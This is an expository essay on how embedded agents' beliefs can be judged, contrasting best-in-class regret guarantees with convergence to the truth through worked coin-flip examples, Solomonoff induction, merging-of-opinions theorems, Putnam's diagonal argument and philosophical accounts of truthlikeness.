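# Best-in-class guarantees and truth-tracking as standards of belief for embedded agents

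## The two standards and a worked example

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. Examples include a person, a robot, and a program running on a computer in the same building as the things it has to predict. Most theories of rational belief start with a reasoner that stands outside a system, has a list of all the ways the system might work, and shifts weight among them as observations come in. An embedded agent usually cannot make such a list, because a true and complete description of its world is more than it can hold.

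An embedded agent's beliefs can be judged by either of two standards. A best-in-class guarantee bounds how much worse a learner does than the best hypothesis on its list, whatever the truth is. Truth-tracking is stricter, because it requires the learner's beliefs to converge to the truth and not only to the best hypothesis available. For example, a learner that has only two hypotheses about a fair coin, both wrong, can meet the first standard without meeting the second.

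### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, so she is smaller than it and made of the same sort of parts. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, drew much the same contrast in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The classical theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from reward, treats an agent as an input channel and an output channel and leaves out the physical world.

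A complete model of Emmy's environment would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which alone would be as big as she is. More memory would not solve the whole problem. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of trying to draw an accurate map of a road still under construction, when the builders will look at the map and then build so as to prove it wrong. *Radical Probabilism* (Demski, 2020) reaches the same result with two ideal reasoners playing rock-paper-scissors. A player cannot perfectly predict anyone who can anticipate the player's expectations and then do something else.

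Demski and Garrabrant add a caveat. The true laws of physics and the initial conditions might be short enough to write down, so an agent much smaller than the world could in principle know them but work out their consequences only very roughly. In one sense that agent would have the truth, but it could not use it as a hypothesis in the ordinary way, because a Bayesian learner needs each hypothesis to give a definite probability for the next observation.

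### Hypotheses, forecasts and losses

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of descriptions of the world to which it can give any weight. Suppose a device outputs 0s and 1s, and the learner's class contains only two hypotheses. Under both, the outputs are independent of each other. Each output is a 1 with probability 0.3 under the 0.3 hypothesis and with probability 0.7 under the 0.7 hypothesis. The learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight of 0.5.

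As data come in, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update the weights. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that data under the hypothesis, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the new weights, called the posterior. If the first output is a 1, the products are 0.35 and 0.15, and after rescaling the 0.7 hypothesis has a weight of 0.7.

The learner forecasts with the mixture, which is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, using the current weights. Before any data, the mixture's probability for a 1 is 0.5. After a single 1, it is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

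Realizability is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the true description of the world. It holds here if the device produces 1s at a rate of 0.7, and fails if the rate is 0.5.

Log loss scores a forecast as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in nats. A forecaster who gave 0.7 to the actual outcome loses 0.357 nats, one who gave 0.5 loses 0.693, and one who gave 0.3 loses 1.204. Lower is better, and the loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

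The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from forecasting with one distribution when another is true. Suppose that the device is fair and someone forecasts 0.7 for a 1 every time. The loss is 0.357 when a 1 appears and 1.204 when a 0 appears, so the average is 0.780. Forecasting the true value, 0.5, would have given an average loss of 0.693, so the divergence is 0.087 nats.

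Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a stated comparison, here the best hypothesis in hindsight. After a single 1, the mixture's loss is 0.693 and the loss of the 0.7 hypothesis is 0.357, so the regret is 0.336.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance on a hundred days, and sees rain on fifty of them, is off by 20 percentage points. Unlike regret, calibration compares forecasts only with what happened, not with any other forecaster.

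### The dominance inequality

The best-in-class guarantee for mixtures takes two lines to prove. Let x be the whole sequence of observations so far, let h be any hypothesis in the class, and let w be its prior weight. The probability M(x) that the mixture gives to the sequence is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the members give to it. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for h:

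M(x) ≥ w · P_h(x)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality and gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of h + ln(1/w).

The step from probabilities to losses works because a forecaster's probability for a whole sequence is the product of its successive forecasts, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. For two 1s in a row, the mixture above gave forecasts of 0.5 and then 0.58, which multiply to 0.29. The weighted sum of the two hypotheses' probabilities for the same sequence is 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.09, also 0.29.

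The bound holds however the data were produced, even if an adversary who has read the learner's forecasts picked them one by one. The learner's total loss exceeds that of h by at most a fixed amount that depends only on w, the prior weight of h. For a prior weight of one in a million, that amount is 13.8 nats, or about a hundred-thousandth of a nat per observation over a million observations. The class can also be infinite, as long as the weights sum to one. The Solomonoff prior spreads its weight over all computable hypotheses, so with that prior the same two-line argument bounds the learner's loss relative to every computable predictor.

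Demski and Garrabrant call this property relative bounded loss and describe the hypotheses as experts whose posterior weights measure how much the learner trusts them. Statisticians have a version for expected losses, which Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, credit to a 1998 paper by Andrew Barron. They point out that Barron was mostly concerned with models that contain the truth, but his proof doesn't require this, so the bound holds even for a completely wrong model.

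One objection, which matters particularly for embedded agents, is that an agent usually can't run a rule that averages over every strategy it could run. A reader raised it in the comments on *Embedded World-Models*, part of the web version of Demski and Garrabrant's essay. Solomonoff's rule is the clearest example, since it averages over computable predictors but is not itself computable. On this view, the guarantee applies only to an evaluator outside the world and is no use to a real agent. Another reader answered that nobody can search the full tree of moves in chess, yet a player who searches a few moves ahead and roughly evaluates the resulting positions plays decently. The objection is strongest for very large classes of hypotheses. An agent with two hypotheses, or two thousand, can run them all, so the guarantee applies to it.

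### Two hypotheses and a fair coin

Now suppose the device is a fair coin and the two hypotheses stay the same. Demski gives a version of this example in *Radical Probabilism*, Grünwald and van Ommen give one with 0.2 and 0.8, and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works it out for any pair p and 1 − p.

Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 hypothesis by 7/3, and each 0 divides them by 7/3. The log odds therefore rise or fall by ln(7/3), about 0.85, at every flip. After any number of flips, they equal about 0.85 times the lead, which is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. The lead also determines everything else about the learner's state.

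| Lead of 1s over 0s | Log odds for the 0.7 hypothesis | Its posterior weight | Forecast for a 1 | Regret (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.845 | 0.638 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 0.927 | 0.671 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 4.24 | 0.986 | 0.694 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 8.47 | 0.9998 | 0.6999 | 0.693 |

When the 0s are ahead, the table is the same with the hypotheses exchanged. The regret is exactly ln 2 − ln(1 + (3/7)^d), where d is the size of the lead, whichever side is ahead. It is zero whenever the numbers of 0s and 1s are equal, and it approaches ln 2 (about 0.693) as the lead grows but never reaches it, so the guarantee holds at every step.

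The beliefs behave very differently. The lead is a random walk with no drift, and such a walk returns to zero and passes every other level, however high or low, infinitely often. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the posterior almost surely has no limit. It comes arbitrarily close to certainty in the 0.7 hypothesis, then in the 0.3 hypothesis, and so on without end. The swings are slow. A typical lead after n flips is around the square root of n, so after 10,000 flips the log odds are commonly around 85 in either direction, giving the disfavoured hypothesis a weight of roughly 10^−37. The learner can expect about 80 returns to even odds in the first 10,000 flips and only about 720 more in the next 990,000.

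Grünwald and van Ommen quantify the false confidence. For their pair of hypotheses, 0.2 and 0.8, at any sample size n there is a probability of at least 0.32 that one hypothesis has a posterior weight of about 2^(−√n/2) or less. At 10,000 flips, that weight is 2^−50. A Bayesian who trusted the posterior would then be sure that one hypothesis was far better than the other, although both are equally bad.

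The KL divergence explains why the posterior never settles on either hypothesis. The average change in the log odds per flip is the difference between the two hypotheses' divergences from the truth. Here both divergences are 0.087, so the average change is zero. If the class also contained the fair coin with some positive weight, the log odds of the fair coin against either rival would rise by 0.087 per flip on average. A hundred flips would typically multiply its odds by about 6,000, and the posterior would converge on it. In Bengio and colleagues' version, the class includes the fair coin but gives it a prior weight of zero, which stays at zero because Bayes' rule only multiplies weights.

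The learner is also poorly calibrated. At the 10,000th flip, there is only about a 4% chance that the lead is smaller than six. Otherwise the forecast is within 0.003 of either 0.3 or 0.7, but the next flip is still a 1 half the time. When the learner forecasts about 70%, 1s therefore come up only about 50% of the time, and more data do not shrink this 20-point gap.

These poor forecasts pass the test because it compares them only with two forecasters that are just as poor. After 10,000 flips, the mixture is less than 0.7 nats behind the better of its two hypotheses, but on average about 840 nats behind a forecaster who said 0.5 every time.

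The endless oscillation depends on the exact tie, but the miscalibration does not. If the coin comes up 1 with probability 0.6, the log odds drift upwards by 0.17 per flip and the posterior converges on the 0.7 hypothesis. The learner ends up steadily forecasting 0.7 for something that happens 60% of the time. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) reports a general result by Robert Berk that fits this case: under a false model and suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. A near-tie also looks like a tie for a long time. With a coin at 0.51, the posterior still favours the 0.3 hypothesis after 2,500 flips in roughly 15% of runs, although the 0.7 hypothesis is closer to the truth.

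### Is the guarantee enough?

In the coin example, the learner fully meets the relative guarantee, but its beliefs never settle on anything true. The dispute is over whether this counts against the learner.

Some argue that a best-in-class guarantee is enough, because a bounded reasoner can only choose among the descriptions it has, and the dominance inequality shows that it will do almost as well as the best of them. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* takes a similar position. It interprets the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities that two models gave to the data, as a comparison of their accumulated one-step-ahead prediction errors. That comparison makes sense whether or not either model is true, and the paper calls the contrary opinion "as popular as it is mistaken". *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* also defends Bayes factors, but describes them as measuring only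 relative performance, so the winning model may still predict abysmally. Its example is a test of one fixed success rate against all lower rates, each equally likely beforehand. If all n trials are successes, the Bayes factor favours the fixed rate by n + 1 to 1. With the rate fixed at 1%, 99 straight successes favour it by 100 to 1, although it gave those data a probability of only 10^−198.

In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski presents the disagreement as a dialogue. His orthodox Bayesian is not troubled by the coin example, because a learner with that prior is certain that the coin is not fair and so has no reason to care how it would perform if the coin were fair. The other speaker, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, replies that the real world is never in the hypothesis class, so the learner is always operating outside it. The Bayesian then concedes that a good prior should have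 a best member to converge to, which is easy to arrange for coins. Laplace's rule of succession, which forecasts a 1 with probability (number of 1s + 1)/(number of flips + 2), works for a coin of any bias.

Jeffrey's stand-in answers with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. Laplace's forecasts for heads swing between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever. The Bayesian can add a hypothesis about long runs, the critic can think of another sequence, and Demski is not sure who would win in the end. The critic does not really need to win, though, because an embedded agent has to stop adding hypotheses at some point, and the true one may not be on its list.

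The difference matters once the learner acts on its forecasts. Suppose that before every flip someone offers it two tickets at 0.6 each, one paying 1 if the coin comes up 1 and the other paying 1 if it comes up 0. The learner values one of the tickets at more than 0.6 and buys it, except when the odds are almost even. Each ticket is worth only 0.5, so over 10,000 flips the learner loses close to 1,000, while its regret in log loss never exceeds 0.693. A defender of the relative standard can correctly reply that a reasoner who stuck to either hypothesis throughout would have lost about as much.

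Demski and Garrabrant do not think such a reply is good enough. In their account, which goes back to 2018, bounded loss is a real achievement, but only in prediction. They want a theory of rational belief for agents inside the world, with foundations about as strong as those Bayesian theory gives agents outside it.

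## Convergence to the truth and its assumptions, 1960 to 2001

The Bayesian theory that Demski and Garrabrant want to match is respected largely because of convergence theorems. From the 1960s onwards, mathematicians proved that a Bayesian learner with the truth in its hypothesis class eventually forecasts almost as well as someone who knows the truth. Such a learner meets both the best-in-class and truth-tracking standards, because the best hypothesis in its class is the true one. Each theorem assumes something about how the prior relates to the truth, and this assumption is hardest to satisfy when the world contains other reasoners who can predict the learner's forecasts.

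### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff, one of the first artificial intelligence researchers, wanted a forecasting method that did not require someone to first pick a short list of hypotheses. He sketched it in a 1960 report and developed it in two papers in 1964. Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, reads its program from a series of fair coin tosses. The Solomonoff prior of a string of bits is the probability that the computer's output begins with that string. A particular ten-bit program comes up about once in a thousand tries, and a particular twenty-bit program about once in a million, so strings with short programs get most of the probability. To forecast the next bit, the method compares the prior probabilities of the string seen so far followed by a 0 and the same string followed by a 1.

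Some programs print a string and then run forever without printing any more. The probabilities of the two strings that are one bit longer therefore add up to less than the probability of the string itself, so Solomonoff rescaled the forecasts to sum to one.

The same prior can also be written as a mixture in which a hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long has a weight w of roughly 2^−K. Solomonoff writes in *Abstracts of Selected Publications* that the 1964 papers contained few rigorous results, although applying the method to a coin of unknown bias had already given him Laplace's rule of succession. The convergence theorem came in 1978 and used the mathematician Leonid Levin's result that the prior dominates every computable probability distribution.

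### The convergence theorem and its proof

Suppose that some computable process generates the bits, possibly at random. At each step, take the difference between the learner's probability for a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The theorem bounds the expected sum of these squares over the whole sequence:

expected total squared error ≤ ½ ln(1/w)

If the shortest program for the process is 100 bits long, ln(1/w) is about 69.3 and the bound is about 35, however long the sequence runs. Over a million bits, the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 3,500.

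For a process with no randomness, the dominance inequality limits the learner's total log loss to 69.3 nats. The learner loses at least 0.693 nats whenever it gives the actual bit a probability of 0.5 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times, once for each bit of the program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the probability given to the wrong bit at step t is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

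The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff imagines asking the system about algebra until its errors are small and then switching to linguistics. The errors return because a process that can answer both kinds of question has a longer program, which has a larger error bound.

The proof has three steps:

1. By the dominance inequality, the learner's total log loss on any sequence exceeds the loss from forecasting with the true probabilities by at most ln(1/w).
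2. Averaged over the sequences that the true process generates, the extra loss at each step is the KL divergence between the true forecast and the learner's.
3. For forecasts of a single bit, the KL divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. Dividing by two gives the bound.

Both steps of the proof use realizability, and the first needs the truth to have a positive weight. If the truth is outside the class, the first step still works with some other hypothesis h of weight w, but the average extra loss relative to h is then the learner's divergence from the truth minus h's. The learner's total divergence is therefore only guaranteed to be at most ln(1/w) plus h's total divergence. In the example of the fair coin and the 0.7 hypothesis, h's divergence is 0.087 nats per flip, or about 870 nats after 10,000 flips, so the bound no longer implies convergence.

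Solomonoff states explicitly that the theorem requires the truth to be computable. This condition applies to the whole sequence, including parts the learner does not care about. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) discusses a sequence in which every second bit copies the bit before it. The rule is easy to spot, but for some uncomputable choices of the other bits, the unrescaled prior's probability for the copied bit does not converge to 1. Solomonoff's rescaling fixes this. The rescaled prior learns any computable rule that determines the bits at positions a program can recognise, but nobody has shown whether this extends to rules with some randomness. The example matters for an agent such as AIXI because its own actions are part of the sequence and come from a process outside its hypothesis class.

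### Merging of opinions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem that does not involve computers. It requires absolute continuity, which means that every event with positive true probability must have positive prior probability. If this condition holds, then with true probability one, the learner's forecasts of the entire future merge with the true ones. That is, the largest gap between the two probabilities, over all future events, shrinks to zero.

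The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an economics teaching project, tracks the ratio of the data's true probability to the learner's probability for the same data. Under absolute continuity, this ratio settles at a finite positive value. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner gives a weight of 0.5 each to the fair coin and the 0.7 coin. As evidence against the 0.7 coin accumulates, the learner's probability for the data approaches half the true probability, so the ratio settles at 2. Further data can then barely change the ratio, so the learner's probabilities for all future data must be close to the true ones.

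Dominance implies absolute continuity, because it gives an event with true probability q a prior probability of at least w times q. The Solomonoff prior therefore merges with every computable truth. But absolute continuity can fail even when a learner's prior seems to exclude no possibility.

Suppose a learner considers every bias of a coin between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the coin is in fact fair. The learner's forecasts for the next flip follow Laplace's rule and converge to 0.5. The frequency of 1s tends to exactly one half with true probability 1, but the learner gives that event a prior probability of zero, because it spreads its weight evenly over a continuum and no single point gets any. No amount of data can raise a probability of zero, so the largest gap between the learner's probability for an event and the true probability stays at 1.

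The failure also affects bets that someone could settle. After a million flips, the learner's forecast for the next flip is usually within 0.001 of one half. The share of 1s in the next hundred million flips is almost certain to be between 0.4998 and 0.5002, but the learner gives this a probability of at most about 31%, because it is still uncertain about the bias by about 0.0005.

Learners can agree with each other without merging with the truth. QuantEcon simulates two agents who watch a coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.65. Their initial forecasts for that probability are 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about 0.01, but the largest gap between their probabilities for future events is still 0.23. That gap also eventually vanishes, yet neither agent merges with the truth, because both always give probability zero to the long-run frequency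 of 1s being exactly 0.65.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer separated these two kinds of success. Strong merging is agreement about the whole future, as in Blackwell and Dubins' theorem. Weak merging is agreement about the next observation, or any fixed number of observations ahead. The learner with the uniform prior merges weakly with the fair coin but not strongly. *Compatible Measures and Merging* introduces almost weak merging, which requires agreement about the near future at all but a negligible fraction of times.

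Describing how the Solomonoff prior converges also requires these weaker notions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the prior merges strongly with every computable truth, but only almost weakly with a coin whose bias no program can compute. Nearly all biases are uncomputable, because there are only countably many programs. The thesis does not describe this as a failure of the prior, and it is hardly one for short-range forecasts.

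Solomonoff's later version of his theorem, which allows the constant w to shrink as the data grow, helps explain why so little goes wrong. With the uniform prior and a fair coin, w falls only to about 1.25/√n after n flips, so the bound on the total squared error is about 2.2 after 10,000 flips and 3.3 after a million. The bound grows so slowly that the error per flip still goes to zero. An agent that only has to predict the next few observations can therefore do without strict absolute continuity, but one that has to commit to a distant outcome may do badly.

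### Putnam's diagonal argument

The Solomonoff prior covers every computable truth, but no program can compute it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had shown in 1963 that any method with such coverage would be uncomputable. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) explains that Putnam was attacking Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which Putnam understood as a design for a machine that could learn any pattern.

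For any forecaster that a computer can run, there is a computable sequence of bits on which the forecaster never gives the actual next bit a probability above 0.5. The first bit is a 0 if the forecaster gives a 1 a probability above 0.5, and a 1 otherwise. Each later bit is set by the same rule, using the forecaster's probability after it has been given the earlier bits. The sequence is computable because a program can generate it by running the forecaster.

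The table applies this recipe to the learner with the 0.3 and 0.7 hypotheses and to Laplace's rule.

| Step | Two-hypothesis forecast for a 1 | Laplace forecast for a 1 | Bit chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0 |

Both learners fail on 101010…, a simple alternating sequence. Adding a hypothesis about alternation would fix that, but the recipe would then produce a different sequence on which the improved learner fails. On the sequence built for it, a forecaster loses at least 0.693 nats per bit, or more than 6,900 nats over 10,000 bits, while the program that generates the sequence would predict it without loss. If the forecaster were a mixture that gave this program positive weight, the dominance inequality would cap the forecaster's total loss at a fixed amount.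 The program must therefore have zero weight, so every computable mixture leaves out at least one computable hypothesis.

Putnam's example of a pattern worth learning was a law that singles out the prime-numbered positions in a sequence. He argued that scientists could discover such a law, so an adequate account of their methods had to allow for it. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He was content with laws under which each observation depends on a fixed number of recent ones. Carnap's restriction is risky in a world with other reasoners, though, because an opponent who can run the learner's program can carry out Putnam's recipe, as the road builders do in Demski and Garrabrant's example.

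Putnam thought the hypothetico-deductive method did better. A scientist using it accepts the first listed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and people can keep adding hypotheses to the list. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, the scientist eventually accepts it for good. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, points out that this guarantee depends on where the hypotheses come from. No program can list exactly the computable hypotheses, so a supply that included them all would be uncomputable. A Bayesian learner given the same supply would do as well, and without it both methods fail.

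Sterkenburg then considers a more modest defence of Solomonoff that treats the members of the hypothesis class as rival forecasting methods. The Solomonoff prior has a best-in-class guarantee against all of them, so it might count as a universal learner, meaning one that succeeds whenever any method does. That would be impressive if the class contained every possible method.

He argues that it does not. A program can approximate the prior probability of a string from below, with estimates that only rise towards the right value. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and when both are still rising the ratio can move either way. A program can therefore compute forecasts only in the limit, by revising them until they settle, without any signal that they have settled. If such methods count as learners, the class of rivals has to include all of them. Putnam's recipe then works again,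 because for any forecaster of this kind there is a sequence, also computable in the limit, on which it fails to converge. The bound relative to Solomonoff's original class still holds, but that class leaves out some of the methods that must count as rivals under this defence.

Solomonoff argued that uncomputability does not prevent people from using approximations for practical prediction. He may well be right about ordinary data. But any approximation that always delivers a forecast in finite time is a computable forecaster, and for every computable forecaster there is a computable sequence on which it fails.

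Letting the list of hypotheses grow, as Putnam suggested, also creates problems. De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, examines several proposals for Bayesians who adopt new hypotheses over time. Under these proposals, a learner can fail to converge even after the true hypothesis has joined the list. New hypotheses that fit the past data too closely may keep arriving, and each can draw weight away from the true one before its predictions fail. The remedy is to give new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. Each is treated as if it had assigned that data the same probability as the learner did, and its prior must stay within set limits. This restores convergence once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

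### Players who learn about each other

An embedded agent's world naturally includes other learners, and game theorists asked what happens when learners learn about each other. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer studied players who meet in the same game again and again. Each has a prior over the other's strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best reply. They assumed a grain of truth, meaning that each prior gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy, though absolute continuity is also enough. Each player's forecasts of the other's play then merge with the truth. Because each is replying to a nearly correct forecast, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

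The assumption is much more demanding than it looks. Suppose Ann and Ben repeatedly play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Each believes that the other's choices are like flips of a coin with an unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, and plays the best reply to the forecast from Laplace's rule. If both choose heads when they are indifferent, Ann plays heads 3 times, then tails 7 times, heads 11 times and tails 15 times. Ben's runs have lengths 1, 5, 9 and 13, and both players' runs keep growing by four.

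Each player's forecast approaches 0.5, and in the long run each does play heads half the time. But a spectator would quickly notice the runs and predict nearly every move by expecting each player to repeat the last one. Ann and Ben never learn to do this. Because each plays a best reply, each follows a fixed rule with no randomness, and neither prior gives any weight to such rules, so their beliefs about each other are false.

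Richer priors do not automatically solve the problem. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that it affects a wide range of repeated games. Roughly, suppose that each player can learn to predict any strategy in a set that is varied enough and treats the two players alike. Then the best reply to such beliefs lies outside the set, so a rational player does something that the other had not prepared for.

Matching pennies also shows why correct prediction and best replies are hard to combine. If Ann thinks Ben is even slightly more likely to play heads than tails, say 50.01%, her best reply is to play heads for certain. If Ben predicts this correctly, he plays tails for certain, and Ann's forecast is badly wrong. Both can be right only if both randomise evenly, but a player who wants only to win has no reason to randomise unless exactly indifferent. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that in some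 games where players are uncertain of each other's payoffs, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use.

None of this contradicts Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which assumes a grain of truth. But it shows that making the players more rational will not make that assumption true. The assumption requires a hypothesis class that contains the best replies to beliefs over that same class. Researchers later built one with a device called a reflective oracle.

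### Certainty of converging

In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that the convergence theorems are an embarrassment to Bayesians. The theorems establish convergence with probability one, but when nobody knows the truth, that probability is the learner's own prior. A Bayesian is therefore certain in advance of converging to the truth. For example, the learner with the 0.3 and 0.7 hypotheses is certain before the first flip that its posterior will settle on one of them, yet with a fair coin the posterior swings back and forth forever.

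Belot's charge also covers priors that seem open-minded, not only those with a short list of hypotheses. Whatever the data so far, they can continue in a way that makes the learner fail. For many such priors, the sequences on which the learner fails are typical in a topological sense. For instance, the learner with the uniform prior over biases is certain that the frequency of 1s will converge, but it does not converge for Demski's coin, where each run of heads or tails is five times as long as the last.

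Adam Elga replied that the certainty depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Bayesians who give up this rule can have doubts about their own convergence. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues objected instead to the topological standard. By that standard, a typical sequence of 0s and 1s has a frequency that swings forever between values close to 0 and values close to 1. A prior that conformed to the standard would hardly be modest, because it would have to be practically certain of such swings.

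The second reply is a good reason not to count typical sequences as likely ones, but neither reply helps a learner whose hypothesis class leaves out the truth. The learner with two hypotheses would have been right to doubt that its posterior would settle when the coin was fair, but it would still have had no third hypothesis to move its weight to.

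## Degrees of closeness to the truth, from 1963

A learner whose hypotheses are all false cannot converge to the truth, but it might still get closer to it. The solar system has eight planets, so someone who thinks it has nine is wrong, but much less wrong than someone who thinks it has nine billion. If closeness to the truth had a clear meaning, an embedded agent could aim for it even when its hypothesis class leaves out the truth. Philosophers call this closeness verisimilitude or truthlikeness, and Karl Popper published the first formal definition in 1963.

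### Popper's definition and why it fails

Popper thought that scientific theories are probably all false and that science makes progress anyway. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) opens with a passage in which Popper explains that he wants to be able to call Einstein's theory of gravity a better approximation to the truth than Newton's, without claiming that Einstein's is true.

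His definition compares the consequences of theories. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if two conditions hold and A does strictly better on at least one of them:

- Every true statement that follows from B also follows from A.
- Every false statement that follows from A also follows from B.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A is that it is cold, rainy and windy, and theory B is that it is cold, dry and windy. A fails both conditions for being closer to the truth than B, even though A has one mistake and B has two.

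A implies a truth that B does not, "it is rainy". But A also implies the falsehood "it is cold", so its extra truth gives it an extra falsehood, "it is cold and rainy", which does not follow from B.

B implies the falsehood "it is dry", and A does not. B therefore also implies "it is hot or dry", which is true because it is hot. A does not imply this truth. If it did, it would also imply "it is dry", because A implies that it is not hot.

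The proof works for any two false theories, A and B. To improve on B, A must either gain a truth or lose a falsehood. If A gains a truth, joining that truth by "and" to any falsehood in A gives a falsehood that follows from A but not from B. If A loses a falsehood g, then for any falsehood f in A, the statement "not f, or g" is a truth that follows from B but not from A.

If theories are compared only by their true consequences, as Popper considered, then any strengthening of a false theory counts as progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese", which would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper responded to the theorem by saying that verisimilitude did not need a precise definition.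 Doing without one may be acceptable for a historian comparing Einstein with Newton, but a program that has to rank its own hypotheses needs a rule it can compute.

### Counting mistakes

Tichý proposed measuring how similar a theory's description is to the actual situation, and Risto Hilpinen independently suggested a related approach. Graham Oddie and Ilkka Niiniluoto later wrote books developing this likeness approach. If the weather is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, there are eight possible situations, and the distance between two of them is the share of these three features on which they differ. If the truth is hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" is at distance 1/3, "cold, dry and windy" at 2/3, and "cold, dry and still" at 1.

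A theory that leaves some features open covers several situations, and philosophers disagree about how to combine their distances from the truth. Averaging them has some attractive results. For example, it puts "hot, rainy and still", which is false, closer to the truth (1/3) than a statement with no information, such as "it is hot or cold" (1/2). But it also puts "hot or dry" further from the truth (0.50) than "hot or dry or windy" (0.48), although both are true and the first is more informative.

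Niiniluoto's measure takes the distance from the truth to the nearest situation the theory allows and averages it with the sum of the distances to all the situations it allows. If one true theory implies another, the more informative one is always closer to the truth on this measure. But if the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, and each mistake counts as 1, "cold, dry and still" is at distance 3 and "cold and dry" is at 3.5, so adding a third mistake brings the theory closer to the truth. The dispute over how to combine distances matters less for a learner whose hypotheses settle every feature it cares about, because each hypothesis then covers only one situation.

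Even with an agreed measure of distance from the truth, true evidence can move a false belief further from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes that there are either 7 planets or 100, learns correctly that there are more than 7, and so concludes that there are 100.

A learner also has to estimate distances without knowing the truth. Niiniluoto does this by averaging a hypothesis's distances from the possible truths, weighted by the learner's probabilities. This estimate is unreliable if the list of possible truths omits the actual one. For example, the learner with the 0.3 and 0.7 hypotheses might observe a fair coin. Once it has seen ten more 1s than 0s, it expects the 0.7 hypothesis to be off by less than 0.0001, but the actual error is 0.2.

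### Miller's translation

Miller raised a deeper objection to the likeness approach. Suppose some forecasters keep the word "hot" but replace "rainy" and "windy" with two new terms. "Minnesotan" means hot if and only if rainy, so weather is minnesotan when it is hot and rainy or cold and dry. "Arizonan" means hot if and only if windy. The new vocabulary can describe all eight situations, but it reverses the order of the three false theories.

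| Theory | Distance in the old terms | Minnesotan? | Arizonan? | Distance in the new terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1/3 | No | No | 1 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2/3 | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| Cold, dry, still | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1/3 |

The new terms are more complicated only if we start from the old ones. Someone who grew up with the new terms would define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan", which is just as complicated.

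Miller extended the argument to numerical predictions in 1975. For instance, if two rooms are both at 20 degrees, and one theory predicts 21 and 19 while another predicts 22 and 22, the first theory is closer for both rooms. But the rooms can also be described by two other numbers, twice the first temperature minus the second and twice the second minus the first. The true value of both numbers is 20. The first theory predicts 23 and 17 and the second predicts 22 and 22, so the second is now closer on both. Miller concluded that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another.

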